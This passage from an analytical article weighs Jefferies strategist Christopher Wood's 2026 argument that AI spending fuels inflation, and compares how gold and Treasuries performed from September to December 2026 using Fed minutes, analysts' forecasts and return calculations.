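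This was already affecting home buyers by November, when mortgage rates had passed 7% and home sales had fallen sharply. In July, the Fed's staff had already found credit generally easy for large companies and somewhat restrictive for small ones and for households. This casts some doubt on the view of economists at the Bank for International Settlements that AI spending had not displaced housing.

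Voters may restrain the build-out more directly. In the November midterm elections, voters in 44 places passed measures to limit data centres, according to a count Lichtenberg cites. In a Pew Research Center survey that summer, 60% of US adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with a new data centre in their area. Local limits might reduce demand for electricians and transformers, though companies could build elsewhere. A shortage of permitted sites would also make existing data centres more expensive to rent.

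The Fed's staff reported in July that inflation was above target in many foreign economies, largely because the war had raised energy and food prices. Most of those economies' central banks had left their interest rates unchanged since the June meeting. Memory chips are expensive everywhere, so if AI demand were a major cause of consumer inflation, one would expect its effect to appear in more countries. This comparison is better evidence about chip prices than about demand for workers and power, because the United States has far more of the data-centre construction.

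### Private analysts on AI, oil and debt

Marc-Antoine Collard of Rothschild & Co has published the view most like Wood's. In the September *Monthly Macro Insights*, quoted earlier on the risk of a long downturn, Collard (2026) wrote that the AI boom was fuelling inflation and pushing up long-term interest rates. He listed AI companies' demand for long-term capital alongside growing government deficits and, like Wood, expected large productivity gains later.

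Others agreed with parts of Wood's argument. In *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them*, Semafor columnist Hoffman (2026) wrote in October that the companies' spending was spreading inflation well beyond Silicon Valley. Michael Howell, head of the research firm GL Indexes, called AI inflationary "whatever the merits" in an interview transcript published by Buyside Digest, *Michael Howell*. But he attributed the price of gold to demand from China rather than to anything the Fed or the European Central Bank had done.

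Donovan put oil first among the Fed's worries and said AI demand was "perhaps" another. Vontobel attributed the summer's rise in long-term yields to concerns about heavy debt issuance, but cited the size of the federal debt when introducing those concerns. It treated AI spending mainly as a question for technology shares.

*Investment Strategy Focus September 2026* (2026), from the French bank BNP Paribas's wealth management arm, came out on 4 September, the same day as the press reports of Wood's note. It also described a flood of government and technology-company bonds, which it attributed to both the technology companies and a US budget deficit of more than 6% of GDP. It noted that the German ten-year yield had reached 3.2%, its highest in 15 years. But its advice differed from Wood's. It recommended buying long-term euro bonds, saying that high yields made this a good time to start.

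A bond's interest can make up for some further fall in its price. An investor who buys a ten-year German bond at 3.2% and holds it for a year loses money only if the yield rises by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Heavy supply is a reason to avoid bonds only if investors haven't already taken it into account. The bank was recommending European bonds, so its advice doesn't directly contradict Wood's dislike of Treasuries, but its argument also applies to them.

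Fewer commentators still expected AI to lower prices soon. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026) asked whether AI and rising investment meant the country could grow faster without inflation. In July some Fed officials also expected production costs to fall eventually, though they disagreed about how long this would take. Wood expected the same in the long run, so he differs from the optimists mainly on timing.

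### What surveys and expert opinion are worth

The typical financial firm in the Fed's Survey of Market Expectations did not forecast the September rate rise. In June the typical respondent thought the most likely outcome was no change in the policy rate until early 2027, followed by a cut, according to the minutes published by the Federal Reserve (2026). In July the median respondent expected no change in 2026 or 2027 and a cut in early 2028, but the Fed raised the rate seven weeks later.

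Market prices were more accurate. At the time of the July survey, they already implied a quarter-point rise by September. The two aren't strictly comparable, because respondents to the June survey gave only the path they thought most likely, while prices also reflect less likely outcomes and what investors will pay for protection against them. Still, the respondents had misjudged either inflation or the Fed, and their interest-rate forecasts don't directly measure how much inflation AI causes.

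Agreement among officials is also limited evidence, because "many participants" indicates roughly how many officials shared a view and is not an estimate of inflation. The October minutes are good evidence that businesses and the Fed's regional contacts were seeing higher technology prices, which official price data confirm. They are weaker evidence that AI was raising prices across the economy, because officials have no better way to trace such an effect than the price indices.

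Not all of these opinions are independent, either. When the Fed's market manager tells the committee that commentators blame AI debt for higher yields, the remark goes into the minutes. Newspapers can then report it as the Fed's own view, and strategists can cite those reports.

Private analysts have commercial interests too. Rothschild & Co, BNP Paribas and UBS manage money for clients, and EY and KPMG sell advice to companies, so none of them gains much by telling customers that nothing needs to change. A manager that recommends buying bonds may also earn fees on them. These interests, like Wood's, are a reason to check the reasoning, but they don't make it wrong.

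Warsh voted to raise rates in September, although he and the president who appointed him had wanted lower rates and he had expected AI to make them possible. Because the vote went against his earlier position, it is better evidence that inflation was a serious problem than another warning from someone who had been predicting it for years. It isn't evidence that AI caused the inflation, since colleagues who blamed energy voted the same way.

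## How gold and long-term Treasury bonds have performed since the note

Wood was right that long-term Treasuries were a poor investment, but gold, which he preferred, did much worse in the first three months. Between 4 September and 4 December 2026, gold fell by 14.4%. A ten-year Treasury lost about 0.6%, even counting interest, and a fund of long-term Treasuries probably lost around 2%.

### Why Wood expects gold to beat Treasuries

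Wood thinks the US government owes too much to afford high interest rates. "I don't believe the US can really raise rates much," he said, according to Business Today's *Jefferies' Christopher Wood sees gold at $10,000 'sooner or later'* (2026), published on 18 September, two days after the Fed raised rates. He therefore still expected the financial repression he had predicted in June. Under that policy, the owner of a thirty-year Treasury would receive every dollar the government promised, but those dollars would buy less than expected. Gold should hold its value better because no government can create more of it.

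The fund manager Larry Lepard supported the same argument with a historical comparison in Kitco News' *‘The math is on gold’s side’* (2026). Federal debt was about 30% of GDP when Paul Volcker's Fed raised interest rates high enough to end the inflation of the 1970s, and it is now about 120%. Raising the interest rate on all that debt by one percentage point would have cost the government 0.3% of GDP a year then, and would cost 1.2%, or nearly $400 billion, today. The government would have to borrow that money too, which could push yields up further.

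High rates are expensive, but policymakers may still accept them. The cost builds up slowly because the government pays the new rate only on bonds it sells from now on. It could therefore bear a year or two of high yields far more easily than if it faced the $400 billion cost at once, and gold could fall a long way in that time.

### Why gold suffers when real yields rise

The usual measure of the interest that gold's owners give up is the real yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In an interview for *Gold’s selloff is sowing the seeds of its next rally* (Christensen, 2026), Iggy Ioppe of the financial technology company Theo Network put the ten-year real yield at roughly 2.9% in late November, up from 1.8% a year earlier.

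In ten years, $1,000 grows to $1,195 in today's purchasing power at 1.8%, and to $1,331 at 2.9%. If investors still expect gold to be worth the same in ten years, its price today has to fall by about 10% to compete with the bond as well as it did before. Gold doesn't follow this rule closely, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Defenders of gold reply that the effect of rising yields on gold depends on why they rise. In Kitco News' *$5,000 gold is back in play* (2026), Aakash Doshi, head of gold strategy at State Street Investment Management, said that yields compete with gold when they rise because of strong growth. If they rise because lenders fear inflation or government deficits, the same fear can lead people to buy gold. By Ioppe's estimate, most of the past year's increase in real yields was the kind that hurts gold, because about two-thirds came from expectations of tighter Fed policy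 and one-third from doubts about the government's credit.

### Gold and Treasury yields from September to December

Gold swung between $4,283 and $4,511 in the week of Wood's note, according to Kitco News' *Wall Street indecisive after gold price rollercoaster ride* (2026). The record below starts on Friday 4 September, when the press reported the note. Prices for that day come from Kitco News' *Gold, silver prices slide as strong payrolls revive Fed-hike trade* (2026), and those for 4 December from its *Gold climbs toward $3,800, silver gains* (2026).

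| Date | Gold, per ounce | Ten-year Treasury yield | News that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | $4,429 | 4.77% | Strong jobs report |
| Around 1 October | $4,111 (week's low) | About 5% in late September | Higher oil prices, stronger dollar |
| 5 November | Above $4,120 | – | Midterm elections |
| 13 November | $3,884 | Just above 5% | Higher inflation than expected |
| 20 November | $3,514 (day's low) | 4.93% | Technology shares plunged |
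| 25 November | $3,426 (day's low) | – | Strong growth and inflation data |
| 4 December | $3,793 | About 5.00% | Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November |

Rising yields and a stronger dollar explain gold's fall in September fairly well. Kristina Hooper of the asset manager Man Group was already discussing a 5% ten-year yield in Kitco News' *Rising inflation risks and bond yields put portfolio diversification back in focus* (2026), published on 25 September. Kitco News' *Wall Street on the brink of bearish majority after gold’s post-payrolls slide* (2026) reports gold's October low and also mentions oil prices and the dollar. The thirty-year yield was about 5.15% in late August. In October it reached its highest level since 2002, according to Szafron (2026), so it must have passed its 2007 peak of 5.41%.

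Gold recovered in early November but then fell again. Consumer prices rose by 0.4% in October, more than expected, and traders began to consider a half-point rate rise in December, according to Kitco's *Wall Street bears abound after inflation sours Fed outlook* (Hoffman, 2026). Wood's case for gold depends on the dollar weakening, but by 13 November it had risen to its highest since April 2025.

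The following week was gold's worst since March. It fell by 9.34%, according to Holmes (2026) in *Gold SWOT*, and touched about $3,500 on 20 November. It fell further on 25 November, to $3,426.35 (Hoffman (2026), *Wall Street’s bullish bets tick higher after gold bounces back above $3,600*), its lowest price since August 2025 and 22.6% below its price at the time of Wood's note. Many reports treated the 20 November price as the low.

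### Returns on $10,000

A fair comparison of the two investments includes the interest on the bonds. An investor who put $10,000 into gold on 4 September had $8,564 on 4 December ($10,000 × 3,793.40 ÷ 4,429.40).

An investor who put $10,000 into a new ten-year Treasury yielding 4.77% earned about $119 in interest over those three months. The yield rose by 0.23 percentage points over the same period. Because the bond had a duration of about 7.7, its price fell by about 1.8% (7.7 × 0.23%), or $177, which left the investor with $9,942.

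At a yield of about 5.2%, a fund of Treasuries with more than twenty years to maturity earned $130 in interest. Such a fund typically has a duration of about 15, so if its yield rose by the same 0.23 percentage points as the ten-year yield, its price fell by about 3.5%. Long-term yields may have risen more than that, so the table also shows an increase of half a percentage point.

| $10,000 invested on 4 September | Change in price | Interest | Value on 4 December |
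|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | −$1,436 | None | $8,564 |
| Ten-year Treasury | −$177 | $119 | $9,942 |
| Long-term Treasury fund, yields up 0.23 points | −$345 | $130 | $9,785 |
| Long-term Treasury fund, yields up 0.50 points | −$750 | $130 | $9,380 |

The fund did better than gold despite the uncertainty about long-term yields. Yields would have had to rise by more than a percentage point, to over 6.2%, for the fund to lose as much as gold did. Short-term Treasury bills beat both, earning about 1% with almost no risk. An investor who shared Wood's dislike of long-term bonds could have held bills instead of gold.

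Shares in gold-mining companies probably lost more than gold itself. If a mine spends $2,000 to produce an ounce, its profit per ounce fell by 26%, from $2,429 to $1,793, when gold fell by 14%, from $4,429 to $3,793. If its shares fell in proportion to its profit, they lost nearly twice as much as gold. Ted Oakley of Oxbow Advisors, a Texas investment firm, had reduced his holdings of miners for this reason. He told Szafron (2026), in *Keep the bullion, cut the miners as tech stocks tumble*, that gold fell by over 20% in 2008 and miners by over 60%.

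Miners' costs have also risen. Diesel became about 12% more expensive in the third quarter, according to Jefferies' metals analysts, but they found that miners' margins were still well above historical averages (Kitco News, *Gold's weakness is a buying opportunity*, 2026). Wide margins may not protect mining shares in the short run, because computerised traders buy and sell the shares along with gold.

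In April, Wood's portfolio for dollar-based pension funds held 45% gold bullion and 25% gold miners. At those weights, and assuming the estimated 26% fall in miners, bullion and miners would each have cut the portfolio's value by about 6.5% since September. Over the longer term, the portfolio has gained greatly from gold, whose price has risen nearly twelvefold since Wood first gave it a large weight in 2002.

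### The technology sell-off and forced selling

In the week to 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 10%, its largest weekly drop since 2020. Nvidia lost 23% after a report that the US securities regulator was investigating its accounting, according to Reuters (2026). Investors bought Treasuries for safety, and the ten-year yield fell 12 basis points on the Friday alone. Gold fell along with technology shares, although lower yields usually help it.

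Peter Boockvar, chief investment officer of OnePoint BFG Wealth Partners, had already offered an explanation on 30 October, when gold dropped below $4,000. He told Szafron there was "a forced seller out there". Suppose an investor has borrowed $60 to buy $100 of shares, and the lender requires the investor's own stake to be at least 40% of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 10%, the stake shrinks to $30, but the lender requires $36. The investor has to find $6 quickly and may sell gold because it is easy to sell.

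Several observations fit this explanation. Gold was moving unusually closely with US shares, and Nitesh Shah of the fund company WisdomTree described one of the longest periods of such high correlation outside the Covid pandemic (Christensen, 2026, *Gold’s fair value remains above $4,000, with risks skewed to the upside*). The analyst Carsten Fritsch pointed out that gold had lost almost 7% in a few days although real interest rates were below their early October level (Christensen, 2026, *Gold's $4,000 support breaks as Fed fears grow*). Exchange-traded funds that own gold for ordinary investors had also kept buying during the correction, which suggests that much of the selling came from traders with borrowed money.

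But forced selling can't explain the whole decline. Gold had already lost about 7%, half its total loss to December, by the start of October, before technology shares peaked on 6 October. Boockvar also judged too early that the selling was nearly over. After he spoke, gold briefly recovered and then fell to $3,426.

Jeff Currie, the commodities analyst who had linked financial repression to inflation in September, gave a broader explanation in *Gold is sold first in a dollar squeeze* (Szafron, 2026). He said too many people needed dollars at once and sold gold to get them, including AI companies borrowing to build data centres, investors covering losses and Middle Eastern governments paying for defence. If Currie is right, competition for capital can push gold down in the short run. Wood could then be correct about the AI companies' demand for capital and still lose money on gold, partly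 because of that demand.

### Wood's later notes

Gold's fall did not make Wood less confident. In September he forecast that gold would reach $10,000 "sooner or later", but he gave no date. Money invested at 5% a year takes about 20 years to grow from $3,793 to $10,000. If gold takes longer than that, an investor would do better holding a 5% Treasury and reinvesting the interest, even if Wood's forecast eventually comes true. His 2009 forecast of $3,500 took about 16 years to come true.

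The day before Wood's note of 5 November, gold rose by almost 3%, its largest gain since August. The dollar and Treasury yields fell as investors wondered, after the midterm elections, whether closer scrutiny of AI investment would slow the economy. These moves fitted Wood's argument that gold could gain from a slowdown in AI spending.

The technology sell-off two weeks later was a harder test. Yields fell, as Wood expected, but gold fell too. AI spending did not fall with share prices, and AI companies kept borrowing heavily in November, so Wood's prediction about a slowdown in spending remains largely untested.

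By late November, Wood was advising investors to accumulate gold during the sell-off, according to Business Today (2026). He cited growing financial stress and a possible reversal of Fed policy. He suspected that investors were selling gold to raise cash and warned that the price could fall further. Gold was around $3,650 when this advice appeared and had risen about 4% by 4 December. Investors who had followed his June suggestion to buy between $3,800 and $4,000 still had a small loss.

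### Can the recommendation be tested?

Wood expects gold to gain from either an AI boom or an AI slump, so it may seem that nothing could count against his advice.

However, Wood's view can be tested. He would be wrong about what US debt makes possible if the Fed raised rates to contain inflation, the government paid the higher interest, and real yields and the dollar stayed high for years. The autumn of 2026 looked like the beginning of that outcome, but three months is too short to confirm it.

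The best defense of Wood's argument is that both of his scenarios depend on the same prediction, that the authorities will hold interest rates down. In a boom they would do so because the debt is too expensive, and in a slump because the economy needs help. Investors can check that prediction against interest rates without knowing what AI companies will do. Pension funds also have good reason to want an asset that does well in more than one scenario.

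In his interview, Currie defended gold's performance in November. He said gold protects investors against a solvency crisis, in which a government can't pay its debts without printing money, but not against a liquidity crisis, in which people with valuable assets are short of cash. In 2008, for example, gold fell sharply during the panic, then rose to record highs over the next three years as the Fed cut rates and bought bonds.

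The insurance argument was weaker after November, because Treasuries protected investors against the fall in technology shares and gold did not. Currie's distinction can also be made to fit any price after the event, if every fall in gold is called a liquidity crisis and every rise a sign of insolvency. To make the theory testable, Wood would need to give a date by which he expects the Fed to reverse course or the Treasury to cap yields.

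In October, Wood's colleagues on the Jefferies metals team forecast a gold price of $5,000 in 2027, because they doubted that the United States could tolerate much higher yields for long. They had just lowered their fourth-quarter forecast to $4,400. On 4 December, gold was 14% below that forecast and would have had to rise 32% to reach $5,000.

An AI slump might also help Treasuries more than gold. LPL Financial's Lawrence Gillum told Reuters that slower AI spending could lower growth and inflation and spare the Fed some rate rises, which would benefit bonds. But Boockvar expected a weaker economy to widen the federal deficit from 6% of GDP to 8% or even 10%, forcing the Treasury to sell many more bonds, which could erode that benefit. Wood's preference for gold over Treasuries in a slump depends heavily on the extra bond sales hurting Treasuries more than slower growth and inflation help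 them.

### What other strategists recommended

Michael Hartnett, Bank of America's chief investment strategist, reached the same conclusion as Wood before the September note. In August he advised clients to hold fewer bonds, avoid the dollar and buy gold because the government and AI companies both needed to borrow so much, according to Fan. Wood was not alone in his view, but anyone who bought gold on Hartnett's advice in August has also lost money.

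BCA Research, a Montreal firm, closed its gold position in November after four years and a gain of 113%. Its commodities strategist, Roukaya Ibrahim, had set $3,700 as the price at which the firm would sell (Christensen, 2026). Selling at a preset price limits losses but doesn't show that the case for gold was wrong, and the price was back above $3,700 within two weeks. Ibrahim planned to buy again once the dollar peaked. She also expected the pressure on prices from semiconductors, energy and tariffs to fade in 2027, which would make the AI boom's inflation temporary.

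Goldman Sachs lowered its forecasts as gold fell. By early November it had cut its target for the end of 2026 from $4,650 to $4,150, and for the end of 2027 from $5,400 to $4,800, according to EconoTimes. Two weeks later Holmes gave the bank's target for the end of 2027 as $4,650. That is still 23% above the December price, so Goldman Sachs remained optimistic about gold.

The French bank Société Générale expected gold to rise but did not share Wood's dislike of Treasuries. It kept 10% of its model portfolio in gold and forecast $5,000 by late 2027, but raised its holding of government bonds by eight percentage points to 25% because it expected Treasury yields to peak early in 2027. *Buy the dip* (Christensen, 2026) also reports that the bank's quantitative model gave gold no weight in its cautious and balanced portfolios.

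These forecasts deserve only modest weight. In August Doshi expected gold to trade between $4,750 and $6,500 by early winter, but on 4 December it was 20% below the bottom of that range. Kitco sells bullion as well as publishing news, and many of the people it interviews manage gold investments, so its coverage probably includes a larger share of optimists than the market does.

Central banks bought a net 321 tonnes of gold in the third quarter, worth about $44 billion and the most in any quarter since 2024, according to the World Gold Council. In 2025 they bought 863 tonnes, compared with an average of about 473 tonnes a year from 2010 to 2021, according to Kitco News' *'Biggest defeat since Vietnam'* (2026). China bought 26 tonnes in October, though Russia was selling at its fastest pace in at least 25 years.

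Boockvar had said in October that purchases of more than 200 tonnes would support his case. Purchases were much higher, and gold still fell to a new low. Ibrahim's judgement that central banks limit how far gold can fall, but can't raise the price while other investors are selling, seems more accurate. Their buying supports Wood's view that governments want alternatives to the dollar, but it is weak evidence about AI because most of the increase came before hyperscalers began borrowing heavily.

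### Why these prices cannot settle the inflation claim

Gold fell on 10 November because inflation was higher than expected and traders thought the Fed would respond. If AI spending adds to inflation and the Fed raises rates to offset it, Wood can be right about inflation but wrong about gold. Gold's fall therefore doesn't show that AI spending has no effect on inflation, and a rise wouldn't have proved his claim that it does.

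AI's likely effects are also too small to detect in gold prices. AI borrowing had added perhaps 5 to 25 basis points to Treasury yields by the autumn. In the earlier calculation, a rise of 1.1 percentage points in the real yield lowered the value of gold by about 10%, so 25 basis points would lower it by 2% or 3%. By comparison, gold lost over 9% in one week of November for reasons that had little to do with consumer prices.

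A 14% change in three months is not very unusual for gold. If its returns vary by about 25% in a typical year, they vary by about half that, or 12.5%, in a typical quarter. The size of the loss also depends on the exact end date. On 4 December gold fell to about $3,630 after the jobs report, then climbed above $3,790 (Hoffman, 2026, *Wall Street abandons bearish bias after gold flirts with $3,800*). At that day's low, the loss since Wood's note would have been 18%.

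Treasury prices are also hard to interpret, because AI was only one of several forces pushing up yields. For inflation alone, Hooper's list of sources in September included two wars, tariffs and immigration policy. An investor can't tell which of these forces raised the ten-year yield from 4.77% to 5.00%.

The Fed's next decision is due on 9 December, and traders expect a quarter-point rise. Christensen (2026) reports in *Gold’s recovery faces a critical test* that David Morrison of the broker Trade Nation thought gold would rebound strongly if the Fed then signalled an end to its rate increases. Wood's clients would welcome a rebound, but if the Fed stopped because employers were cutting jobs, it would not confirm that federal debt had forced the Fed to stop, or that AI spending had raised inflation.
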